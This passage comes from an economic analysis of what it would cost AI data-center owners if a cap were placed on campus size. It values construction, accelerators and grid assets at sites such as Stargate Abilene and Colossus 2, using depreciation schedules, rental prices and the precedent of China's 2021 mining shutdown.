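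Van Nieuwerburgh's two drafts give the same $5.6 billion total for computing equipment but derive it from different assumptions, so their agreement does little to confirm the figure. The March 2026 draft assumes that 70 percent of the 200 megawatts would serve AI chips, at $40 million per megawatt. The September version assumes more megawatts of computing equipment at a lower cost per megawatt.

Foxconn's figure is higher mainly because it is based on newer machines. Its racks cost $32 per watt if the gigawatt is IT power, or $39 if it is facility power, compared with $28 for Van Nieuwerburgh's. This is some evidence against Epoch AI's assumption that the cost of AI chips per watt barely changes between generations. Rack prices are uncertain. Mujtaba also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, which would reduce the cost of a gigawatt by almost $4 billion.

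An estimate for an existing campus should use the price its owner paid. Foxconn's estimate is useful for sites now being fitted out, or for calculating the cost of refilling an old data hall, but it would overstate the cost of a hall that opened in 2025.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* gives a lower range of $21 million to $31 million per megawatt with chips and servers in place, and $8 million to $14 million for the shell alone. If those are megawatts of facility power, Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt is near the top of that first range and Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion is well above it. The estimates for buildings and power agree better. Epoch AI's works out at about $9.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power and Van Nieuwerburgh's at $13 billion, both within the law firm's range for the shell.

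The most dependable result is the share of the money that goes into computing equipment, which is about two thirds in all three detailed estimates even though their totals differ by many billions.

### The five largest sites

The next table applies Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion to the five largest campuses in its directory, as listed in late 2026. The facility power figure for Abilene comes from Epoch AI's study of that site. The others use Epoch AI's standard ratios of 1.2 and 1.4, and could be well off for a particular campus.

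| Campus | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW, approximate) | Cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,744 | $47.3 billion |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,244 | $39.4 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,176 | $31.3 billion |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 811 | $25.7 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 763 | $24.2 billion |
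| Total | | 4,419 | 5,738 | $167.9 billion |

About $115 billion of the total is for servers and networks, and $53 billion is for buildings, land and utility works.

These are the largest known sites, and there may be others. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity now installed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The directory covers the United States better than other countries.

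The uniform rate also hides differences between campuses. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, but the model prices it as if it held Nvidia systems. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, so the modelled cost is about $48,000 for each, compared with $31,000 at Abilene. Amazon may have accepted a higher cost for the same computing power to use its own chips. More likely, it paid less per watt than the model assumes, since it designs the chips and does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. Estimating New Carlisle alone would require Amazon's costs, which could change the site's total by billions of dollars.

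### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is the easiest of the five sites to follow because its eight buildings are nearly identical and opened over about 13 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each opening from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power (MW) | Cumulative cost |
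|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | $3.9 billion |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 | $7.8 billion |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 | $15.6 billion |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 | $23.4 billion |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 (the last two estimated) | 824 | $31.2 billion |

The evidence for these dates varies in strength. On Oracle's earnings call of 10 September, an executive said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, had been delivered to the customer. That confirms the count and the figure of 103 megawatts per building. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI inferred 1 November from the pace of an earlier building's progress, so the timing of $7.8 billion, a quarter of the campus's cost, is an extrapolation.

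The cumulative cost also lags behind actual spending because Epoch AI adds a building's whole cost only when the building starts operating. In late July 2026, Buildings 5 to 8 had walls and roofs, and workers were fitting them out, but the total of $15.6 billion did not yet include them. At the model's rate, constructing those four buildings costs about $4.9 billion, much of which the developer must already have spent. An estimate for a cap that took effect on that date would have to add the amount already spent.

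Abilene is also an example of how much a cap's effect depends on its wording. The campus has 824 megawatts of IT power, so a limit of 1,000 megawatts of IT power would not apply to it. For facility power, Epoch AI compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147, which gives 1,176 megawatts for the eight buildings. Even the lowest estimate gives 1,112, so a limit of 1,000 megawatts of facility power would cover the campus. A limit of 1,000 megawatts on average consumption probably would not, since typical use of 60 to 80 percent of capacity comes to between 706 and 941 megawatts.

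Six buildings have 882 megawatts of facility power and seven have 1,029, so the campus passed one gigawatt only when the seventh opened. A law that measured the grid connection could have covered the campus sooner. The site has a 200-megawatt substation and a one-gigawatt substation, and the larger one looked complete by July.

When a cap is close to a campus's actual size, a small error in estimating that size becomes a large error in the part above the cap. At 1,176 megawatts, the excess over 1,000 is 15 percent of the site, or equipment that cost about $4.7 billion. At the lowest of the six estimates, it would be 10 percent, or $3.1 billion, and at the highest, 34 percent, or $10.7 billion. In such cases, an estimator should put more effort into measuring power than into estimating the cost per gigawatt.

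### Why the reported sums for Abilene are higher

News reports in 2025 put Oracle's order of Nvidia chips for Abilene at about $40 billion and the funding for the project at about $15 billion. The total of about $55 billion is 76 percent more than Epoch AI's model estimate of $31.2 billion. No public document resolves the difference, but simple checks narrow it down.

The model's total consists of about $21 billion for computing equipment and $10 billion for construction. A calculation from the number of chips gives a similar equipment figure. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 holds about 50,000 accelerators, and the other buildings have the same computing capacity, so the campus would hold about 400,000, or about 5,600 racks of 72. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $4 million per rack, these would cost about $22 billion.

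If the $40 billion order were for the same racks, each would cost more than $7 million, which is hard to believe for this generation. At $4 million each, $40 billion would buy about 10,000 racks, nearly twice as many as the eight buildings hold. The reported sum may therefore include machines for other sites, later deliveries, or networks, storage and support. Nvidia's product names could also have confused the count. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but Epoch AI warns that industry sources often use the name for a single GPU. The same number of GB200s could therefore mean twice as many GPUs in one source as in another.

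The $15 billion of project funding is easier to explain. If it was for land, buildings and power, as a developer's funding normally is, it should be compared with the $10 billion for construction. The model omits the site's gas power plant, which would account for part of the gap. Interest during construction and reserves for overruns would probably account for more. Some of the funding may also be unspent, so it is only an upper limit on what the developer has spent from that source.

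Applying Van Nieuwerburgh's costs to Abilene's IT power gives about $41 billion. A reasonable range for the equipment and buildings on the site is therefore $31 billion to $41 billion, plus the cost of the gas plant. Using the full $55 billion would require evidence that every machine in the order had arrived at Abilene.

### Checking the model against SpaceX's accounts

Published accounts provide a test that does not depend on satellite images. SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI in February 2026, and with it Colossus 2 and the older Colossus site nearby. The prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 public share sale lists $22.7 billion of servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier.

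That figure is almost certainly the purchase cost before depreciation. The servers, satellites and machinery together come to $41.0 billion, and all of the company's property was worth $42.6 billion after depreciation. If the $41.0 billion were also after depreciation, only $1.6 billion would remain for every building, launch site and unfinished project.

SpaceX reported a "nameplate compute draw" of 0.8 gigawatts on the same date. Dividing the server total by that draw gives about $28 billion per gigawatt, 9 percent more than Epoch AI's $26 billion. Rounding alone could put the true figure between $27 billion and $30 billion. The total also includes servers for the social network X, which SpaceX owns, and perhaps machines that had arrived but were not yet running.

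The comparison assumes that nameplate draw is close to IT power. The prospectus supports this assumption by describing the two Colossus sites as providing about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power", with more power available for data center operations. If nameplate draw included cooling, the servers would have cost nearer $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the model's estimate would be far too low.

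SpaceX's AI business paid $18.8 billion for property and equipment from 2023 to 2025, less than the recorded cost of its servers alone. Unpaid bills help explain the gap. At the end of 2025, the company as a whole owed $7.1 billion for property it had already received. An inventory should include equipment that has been received but not paid for, because the company owes the money whatever happens to the campus.

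Spending then accelerated. The AI business spent another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports $15.8 billion in the second. That brings the total since 2023 to about $42 billion. The company's computing capacity had by then reached 1.4 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so it had spent about $30 billion per gigawatt, a fifth below Epoch AI's $38 billion.

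Unpaid bills could explain some of this gap, and cheap construction might explain the rest. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The benchmark must therefore be around $11 million, which matches Van Nieuwerburgh's cost for buildings and cooling, so the $2.7 million almost certainly excludes chips. It is equivalent to $2.7 billion per gigawatt, and adding the $28 billion for servers gives about $31 billion, close to what the spending figures imply.

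Morningstar treats the $2.7 million as the whole investment and concludes that the company's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with Anthropic would repay the infrastructure in under a month. If a gigawatt cost $31 billion with chips included, repaying it would take 25 months of such payments, not counting running costs.

The match at $31 billion is encouraging but could be partly luck, because the spending does not correspond closely to the chips now running. Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways* quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying that the company aims to have far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than GPUs, because GPUs are so much more expensive. Some of the $42 billion has therefore paid for capacity that does not yet have chips. A cap on Colossus 2 could leave that equipment unused even if every installed chip kept running.

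At $31 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost about $39 billion instead of the $47 billion in the table. Neither figure can be checked against the accounts, because they combine both Colossus sites with the rest of the AI business. The accounts also go out of date quickly. SpaceX's total property after depreciation rose from $42.6 billion to $53.9 billion in the first three months of 2026, so the newer balance sheet in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 30 September is a better starting point for valuing its assets now.

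### How far the total could be off

The $168 billion estimate for the five largest sites could be off because of errors in the megawatts or in the price per megawatt. Errors in the megawatts partly cancel out across sites. If each site's IT power estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and the errors are independent, the total should have an 80 percent chance of being within about 16 percent, or between $141 billion and $195 billion. The 80 percent range for a single site is much wider, at $18 billion to $36 billion for Prometheus. The errors may not be fully independent, since the same cooling model is used for many sites, but company statements have already confirmed most of Abilene's power.

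An error in the assumed cost per gigawatt shifts the estimates for all sites in the same direction, so it does not cancel out in the total. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost would raise the total to $217 billion, and the $31 billion per gigawatt from SpaceX's accounts would lower it to $137 billion. An estimator who has to give one total can reasonably use Epoch AI's cost, which lies between the two, but should also report the high and low totals.

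Mixing up facility power and IT power causes an error of similar size and is easy to avoid. Multiplying Abilene's facility power by the cost per gigawatt of IT power gives $44.7 billion, 43 percent above the model's own figure. Multiplying its IT power by the cost per gigawatt of facility power gives $24.7 billion, 21 percent below it.

Announced totals can inflate an inventory far more. Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but said in the same remarks that he did not expect to reach it. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion, about 18 times what the AI business had spent by the middle of 2026. That total also includes chips, which the target does not cover. An inventory of existing sites should count only delivered equipment and work the owner can no longer cancel.

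Some announced totals are too low because they leave out the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the investment in Hyperion, a campus of roughly two gigawatts that Meta is developing, at about $30 billion. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to the usual cost of buildings and power alone, so an estimator should find out who is buying the chips before comparing the figure with Abilene's.

Leases can lead to double counting. A tenant's rent repays what the landlord spent on the building, so adding promised rent to construction cost counts the building twice. The same problem arises with chips. In November 2025 and January 2026, a SpaceX subsidiary sold AI equipment and leased it back. Accounting rules treated both deals as borrowing, so SpaceX kept the equipment on its books as property and recorded $9.0 billion of debt. Adding that debt, or the value the buyer recorded for the same equipment,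 to the value of SpaceX's servers would overstate the investment by billions of dollars.

The remedy is to list each physical asset once, at the price its first user paid, and to record in separate columns who owns it, who rents it and who has lent against it. At Abilene, the list would begin with about $21 billion of computing equipment owned by Oracle and $10 billion of buildings, land and utility works on the developer's side, followed by the gas plant, whose cost has not yet been found.

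## Valuing the accelerators

Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a gigawatt campus, so the size of the loss depends largely on what the chips are worth on the day a cap takes effect. Companies spread the purchase price over five or six years in their accounts, but some old chips rented for more per hour during 2026 than they had the year before.

### Why chips lose value

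An accelerator hardly slows down with age, but it loses value because newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity. Suppose a chip cost $40,000, and a new model costs $50,000 and does two and a half times the work. New hardware could do the old chip's work for $20,000, so nobody who can get the new model should pay more than that for the old one. The old chip also uses more electricity for the same work, which lowers its price further.

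Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, calls this $20,000 the replacement value. He distinguishes it from book value, value in use (the present value of the cash a chip helps its owner earn) and exit value (what a buyer would pay today). For a chip the owner meant to keep, value in use is the right measure of its worth without the cap. Exit value matters when the cap forces a sale.

A fixed supply of power gives owners another reason to replace old chips, because each one uses electricity that a newer chip could use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists late-November rents of $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and $10.85 for the much newer B300. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and a B300 needs about 2 kilowatts. The H100 therefore brings in about $2.30 an hour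 per kilowatt, and the B300 about $5.50.

The owner would have to buy the B300, which costs about $56,000 including its share of the rack. Epoch AI counts 24 percent of a server's price as a yearly charge for wear and the cost of capital. If the chip is rented out 70 percent of the time, that charge comes to about $2.20 per rented hour. After paying the charge, the owner would still earn about $4.40 per kilowatt, nearly twice as much as from the H100. At those prices, an owner short of power would replace H100s that were still making money.

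The swap works only if the owner can get the new chips and cool them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* says power constraints and legacy infrastructure keep old chips profitable. In an older, air-cooled hall, the chips already installed may be the best use of the electricity. At a gigawatt campus built for liquid-cooled racks, new chips are a better use, so the owner will probably replace the old ones sooner.

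### The lives in company accounts

Between 2017 and 2019, Amazon depreciated its servers over three years, while Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft used four, according to theCUBE Research. All the large owners now depreciate their servers over longer periods.

| Company | Life of servers in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for a subset since January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years |
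| Microsoft | Six years for cloud servers |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most servers |
| Oracle | Five or six years |
| CoreWeave | Six years |

The CoreWeave figure comes from Introl's *GPU Depreciation Strategies*, which also notes that Microsoft's filings give a range of two to six years for equipment. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) lists Oracle among the companies that now use five or six years, but does not specify which of the two Oracle uses.

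Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for depreciation in the same reporting season that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed this to the faster pace of technology, especially in AI. According to a Hudson Labs table of company disclosures, the change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025. Meta's longer life reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion that year.

These choices affect any estimate based on book value. For chips that cost $26 billion, a five-year schedule leaves $10.4 billion on the books after three years, and a six-year schedule leaves $13 billion. Two owners of identical campuses could therefore report losses $2.6 billion apart. Cooper explains that American accounting rules also let a company depreciate a large asset as a whole, while international rules require it to depreciate each costly component separately. Under the American rules, one recorded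 life may therefore cover chips, racks and network equipment that age at different rates.

### Are the lives too long?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks companies depreciate their chips over too many years. According to the National Law Review, he puts a chip's economic life closer to two or three years, which is how often he believes companies replace their hardware. He estimates that the longer schedules will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips stay useful.

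Records of failures and retirements support Nvidia's position on how long accelerators physically last. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites an American research cluster that each year replaced 0.36 percent of its A100s, which date from 2020, and 0.82 percent of its H100s, the A100's successor. Those rates come from only six replaced cards, two of them H100s, so the H100 rate is especially uncertain. But Microsoft retired the still older V100 from its cloud only after eight years, and an Alphabet executive said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

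Some sources cite a much higher failure rate for H100s, about 9 percent a year. That figure is annualized from a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty GPUs and memory caused 220 unplanned interruptions. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions rather than GPUs that needed replacing, and that restarting the job clears most memory errors.

However, as Rajgopal notes, the fact that an old chip still works does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. The timing of the income also matters. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli assumes about $12,000 a year for the next three, so about half of the six-year total comes in the first two years.

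Cooper defends the companies on other grounds. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so different plans can justify different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should also allow for their resale price, which narrows the gap in yearly depreciation. If a company assumes too long a life, it records a loss later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early.

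Burry may be right about some chips and wrong about others. The A100 has already lasted longer than he estimated, but it came out before the AI boom, and its owners benefited from a surge in demand that buyers of later chips cannot count on. The evidence on earnings is the part of the dispute that helps in estimating stranded value. After two years, Zeoli's H100 had a straight-line book value of about $26,700 but was still expected to produce about $50,700 in income, before discounting. A cap that idled it on that date would have cost its owner far more than its book value.

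The accounts may also omit a loss that has occurred. Under American rules, as Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from a group of assets falls below their book value. Suppose the group has a book value of $15.6 billion, and a cap cuts its expected cash from $24 billion to $17 billion. The owner expects $7 billion less but records no write-down, because $17 billion still exceeds the book value.

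### What the rental market pays

H100 rents fell for more than two years and then rose.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8.00 | Market rent |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| Late November 2026 | $2.95 to $3.11 | Two rental indexes |

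The first six prices are from Zeoli. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the same rise in one-year contracts between October and March, and reports that capacity for immediate hire had sold out for every GPU type. The highest November figure is from 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Yahoo Finance article. The summary puts the increase over the year at nearly 60 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told investors that prices for its A100 and H100 families had risen 30 to 50 percent in one quarter.

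Part of the apparent movement in rental prices comes from mixing advertised rates with the prices of completed deals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 paid in actual deals in mid-October with a median advertised rate of $3.53. An estimator who used the advertised rate would overstate the chip's revenue by 29 percent. Using one index of completed deals throughout is safest.

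The most likely reason for the rise is a shortage of newer chips. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), describes companies that turned to the H100 because they could not get enough of Nvidia's latest chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests that demand for running open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a longer-lasting reason. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Ornn sells data on chip prices to the market it describes, but its argument is relevant to a limit on training, which would leave running these models legal.

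星島日報 also reports a more pessimistic explanation for the high rents from the financial website ZeroHedge, which is that lenders had become less willing to lend against chips, so some companies rented because they could not borrow enough to buy. If so, high rents could coexist with weak resale prices. Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since October. An estimator should therefore not assume that the rents of late 2026 will last.

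Rents are easier to find than resale prices, because few owners sell used AI chips and the prices swing with shortages and gluts. A rough resale value can be worked out from the income a buyer would expect. Take a three-year-old H100 with three years left, rented 70 percent of the time at $2.35 an hour. It costs about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for space in a data center. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth:

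- about $30,000 if rents stay level
- about $24,000 if they fall 18 percent a year, as A100 rents have since 2020
- about $19,000 if they fall 35 percent a year.

The accelerator's book value on a six-year schedule would be $20,000. The calculation deducts rent for the hall so that the hall's value isn't counted twice. A real buyer would probably pay less, because it would have to collect, test and reinstall the equipment and bear the risk that rents fall faster than assumed.

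### Schedules for $26 billion of chips

Epoch AI's model campus, with one gigawatt of IT power, holds $26 billion of servers and network equipment. The table gives the equipment's remaining value in billions of dollars, assuming the owner installed all of it on the same day.

| Years after installation | Straight line, five years | Straight line, six years | Sum of years' digits, six years | Falling 35 percent a year |
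|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The sum-of-years'-digits method charges more of the cost in the early years. Over six years the digits add to 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth. Zeoli found that the method closely matched the cash from his H100, though no company in the industry seems to use it.

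A 35 percent annual fall in value is steep but has some support. H100 rents fell by close to 40 percent a year from summer 2023 to early 2025, and by about 28 percent a year from summer 2023 to September 2026. A chip's value can fall faster than its rent because the chip also has fewer years left to earn rent.

The choice of schedule matters most in the middle years. The 35 percent schedule leaves $4.6 billion less value than the five-year straight line after two years, but $3 billion more after five, when the straight line has reached zero even though the chips may still be earning. At a real campus, each batch of chips needs its own starting date, so chips in a building that opened a year after the first should be valued one row higher in the table.

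Epoch AI's central estimate is that such a campus costs $8.5 billion a year to run, including electricity, staff and a yearly share of the construction cost. This rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A shorter equipment life makes a campus more expensive to own but leaves less value for a cap to strand. Under straight-line depreciation, equipment with a three-year life would have $8.7 billion of value left after two years, compared with $18.6 billion for equipment with a seven-year life. An owner that tells investors its chips will last seven years would be consistent in arguing in court that a cap destroyed most of their value, but one that plans to replace them after three years has much less to claim.

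### Where the displaced chips could go

A chip that has to leave a capped campus keeps most of its value only if another site can soon run it. Cooling rules out many existing data centers, which Van Nieuwerburgh notes could not take the newest racks without extensive retrofits. The best destinations are new halls that have power and cooling but no chips yet, such as the spare capacity SpaceX says it wants to build. H100s in air-cooled servers would be easier to place, but the newest campuses have few of them.

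If chips lose 35 percent of their value a year, they lose 19 percent during six months in storage. At two years old, the chips for the whole $26 billion campus would be worth about $11 billion, so storing them for six months would lose $2.1 billion, excluding the cost of moving the racks.

The law can also prevent owners from selling displaced chips in some countries. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. Analysts who assume that displaced chips will be sold abroad have to check that the owner could export them.

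Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, reports that Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. That promise supports the value of CoreWeave's chips when customers are scarce, but it might not help after a cap. That would depend on the contract's wording, since Nvidia could argue that capacity no one may legally run is not for sale.

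Custom chips such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs have fewer outside buyers because they depend on their maker's own servers and software. Rajgopal warns that the exit value of specialised equipment can be far below its value in use because no one else needs it. Amazon reported in mid-2026 that its chips business had passed an annual sales rate of $25 billion. That shows strong demand for the chips, but it is weak evidence of a market for used ones because customers mostly rent them inside Amazon's data centers.

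At a campus like New Carlisle, the value of the Trainium chips depends mainly on whether Amazon could run them at another of its own sites. If it could, the thin outside market would hardly matter, but if its other sites were full, the chips might sell for little more than the value of their parts.

Nvidia's H20 is a precedent for a chip with a narrow market. Nvidia designed it for China, with performance low enough to meet American export rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it there. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to 27 April for surplus stock and orders already placed with suppliers. It had first expected to lose $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials.

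Nvidia recovered a little more in the next quarter, when it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million, or 4 percent, of the earlier write-down. The company also said that the rule had stopped it shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter and would cost it about $8 billion of sales in the second. Using these lost sales to measure stranded investment would overstate it. They were more than twice the write-down because they included profit, and chips that Nvidia had not yet made.

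The H20 was weak compared with the chips other buyers could get, which limited its value elsewhere. Nvidia's unrestricted chips would have many more potential buyers. Trainium and TPUs probably fall between the two, since they are competitive chips but have few independent operators.

### What happened to China's mining machines

In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities shut down the country's cryptocurrency mines, halls of specialised computers that earn bitcoin by performing calculations. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. Bitcoin computing worldwide fell by 38 percent in June.

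Many owners shipped their machines abroad. The American share of bitcoin computing rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent by the end of August, and Kazakhstan's reached 18 percent. The world total had returned to its earlier peak by about the end of the year. Relocation explains only part of that recovery, because some miners in China had carried on in secret and manufacturers were delivering new machines throughout. Cambridge later estimated that about a fifth of the world total was back in China.

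The shutdown lowered the value of mining machines left without power but raised the bitcoin earnings of identical machines that were still running. So many used machines came up for sale that Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, suspended some of its own sales to support prices. Bitcoin's price roughly halved between April and July, which also pushed machine prices down. The network pays out a nearly fixed amount of bitcoin each day, so with 38 percent less computing, each remaining machine could expect about 60 percent more bitcoin once the network had adjusted.

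AI racks would be harder to move than mining machines. A typical mining machine of that time was an air-cooled box that used about 3 kilowatts and could run by itself in a shed or shipping container. A liquid-cooled AI rack needs more than 40 times as much power and has its full value only when fast links connect it to other racks. Six months is therefore an optimistic estimate for relocation unless the destination halls were already complete.

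### Scarcer computing or a glut of chips

A cap on AI campuses could produce the same two effects. It would raise the price of permitted computing if it kept a large number of chips from running anywhere, customers still wanted the work done, and other sites could legally do it. Higher rents would offset part of the owner's loss. If the owner kept half of the two-year-old campus running, the chips in that half would be worth $5.5 billion on the 35 percent schedule. If scarcity raised their value by 20 percent, the owner would recover $1.1 billion.

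Resale prices would fall if more chips came up for sale than other sites had room to run. They would also fall if the law restricted what chips could be used for, because buyers would have less use for them at any site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create both conditions, since it bans large training runs and requires approval for every chip transfer.

The number of campuses affected is a rough guide to how far chip prices would move. A cap of 500 megawatts of IT power per campus would displace about 1,900 megawatts at the five largest known sites. Epoch AI's directory, scaled up for the sites it misses, suggests a world total of about 34 gigawatts, so the displaced chips would be about 6 percent of the total. A market as short of chips as that of late 2026 could absorb them within months if it had enough data center space. A similar cap on one campus would barely affect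 prices. A worldwide limit at a much lower level would leave most of the displaced chips with no site to run them.

These assumptions lead to very different losses for half of the model campus two years after installation. The displaced equipment cost $13 billion. Its book value is $7.8 billion on the five-year schedule, but it is worth $5.5 billion if it has lost 35 percent of its value each year. We assume that moving and reinstalling it costs 5 percent of the purchase price.

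| What happens to the displaced chips | Loss, with chips worth $5.5 billion |
|---|---|
| All run at another site after six months | $1.7 billion |
| Half move in the same way, and the rest sell for 40 percent of their value | $2.5 billion |
| None can legally run, and nobody buys them | $5.5 billion |

Five-year straight-line depreciation would instead raise the first figure to about $2 billion and the last to $7.8 billion. With either schedule, the loss is at least three times as large if the chips cannot run elsewhere, so an estimator should find out where they could run before refining the depreciation rate.

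## Valuing the buildings, cooling and grid connection

A third of a campus's cost, about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, goes to assets other than computing equipment, and these can last for decades. An owner can move accelerators to another site but not foundations, and the right to draw a gigawatt from the grid applies at one location. The loss on these assets therefore depends mainly on who else could use them at the same site.

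### What each piece costs and how long it lasts

No public source breaks down the $12 billion in full, but several partial ones allow a rough split. McKinsey figures in Uniqus' *Building the AI Backbone* (2026) attribute 25 percent of data center spending to power and cooling and 15 percent to property and structures. Dividing the $12 billion in those proportions gives $7.5 billion for power and cooling and $4.5 billion for property and structures. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts cooling at 8 percent of the total cost of an AI data center, or about $3 billion of $38 billion. Substations and grid connections make up 15 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for buildings and power, which would be $1.8 billion here. Subtracting both from the $7.5 billion leaves $2.7 billion for the electrical equipment inside the site. The table assumes that $0.8 billion of this is for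 generators, and that land costs $0.3 billion.

| Piece | Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Typical life | Can the owner move or reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $0.3 billion | Does not wear out | Reuse in place |
| Shell and interior | $4.2 billion | 25 to 40 years | Cannot move; reuse depends on the tenant |
| Chillers, cooling towers and liquid loops | $3.0 billion | 15 to 20 years | Can move the outdoor units, but little of the pipework |
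| Transformers, switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies | $1.9 billion | 25 to 30 years | Can move most of it |
| Backup generators | $0.8 billion | 35 years | Can move them |
| Substation, grid connection and fibre | $1.8 billion | About 30 years | Reuse in place |

The lifespans for cooling and electrical equipment come from a sample list in Uptime Institute's *Advisory Equipment LifeCycle Management* (2025), which warns that actual lifespans vary widely between organizations. The figure for the grid connection assumes it lasts as long as a transformer. O'Neil (2025), in *Expected Useful Life (EUL) for data center equipment*, compared 18 operators' answers on the lifespans of 18 kinds of equipment. The midpoint was about 22 years, and the standard deviation was typically around 23 percent of the mean, or about five years. Eleven of the operators were ordinary companies running their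 own data centers, so the survey is weak evidence about equipment that runs near full load at a gigawatt site.

Some parts wear out much sooner. According to BGR's *What Is The Lifespan Of A Data Center?*, batteries and capacitors fail within five to seven years, and chillers need rebuilding or refitting after 10 to 15. An estimator who gives a whole power system a 25-year life should include replacement batteries in the system's running costs.

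Dividing each cost by the midpoint of its range of useful lives gives an average life of about 26 years, excluding land. A 20-year schedule is a reasonable round figure because equipment can become obsolete before it wears out. *Seven Factors Transforming AI Data Center Valuation* (2026), by the valuation firm Kroll, finds that short-lived fixtures make up a growing share of the cost of these sites and that their useful lives are getting shorter.

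Shortages raise the resale value of electrical equipment. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports backlogs of several years for transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and other grid equipment. A developer facing such a wait might pay close to the new price for a two-year-old transformer of the right voltage. The pipes that carry coolant to the racks have no comparable market, because they are sized for one hall and removing them takes labour.

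### Why few other tenants suit an AI hall

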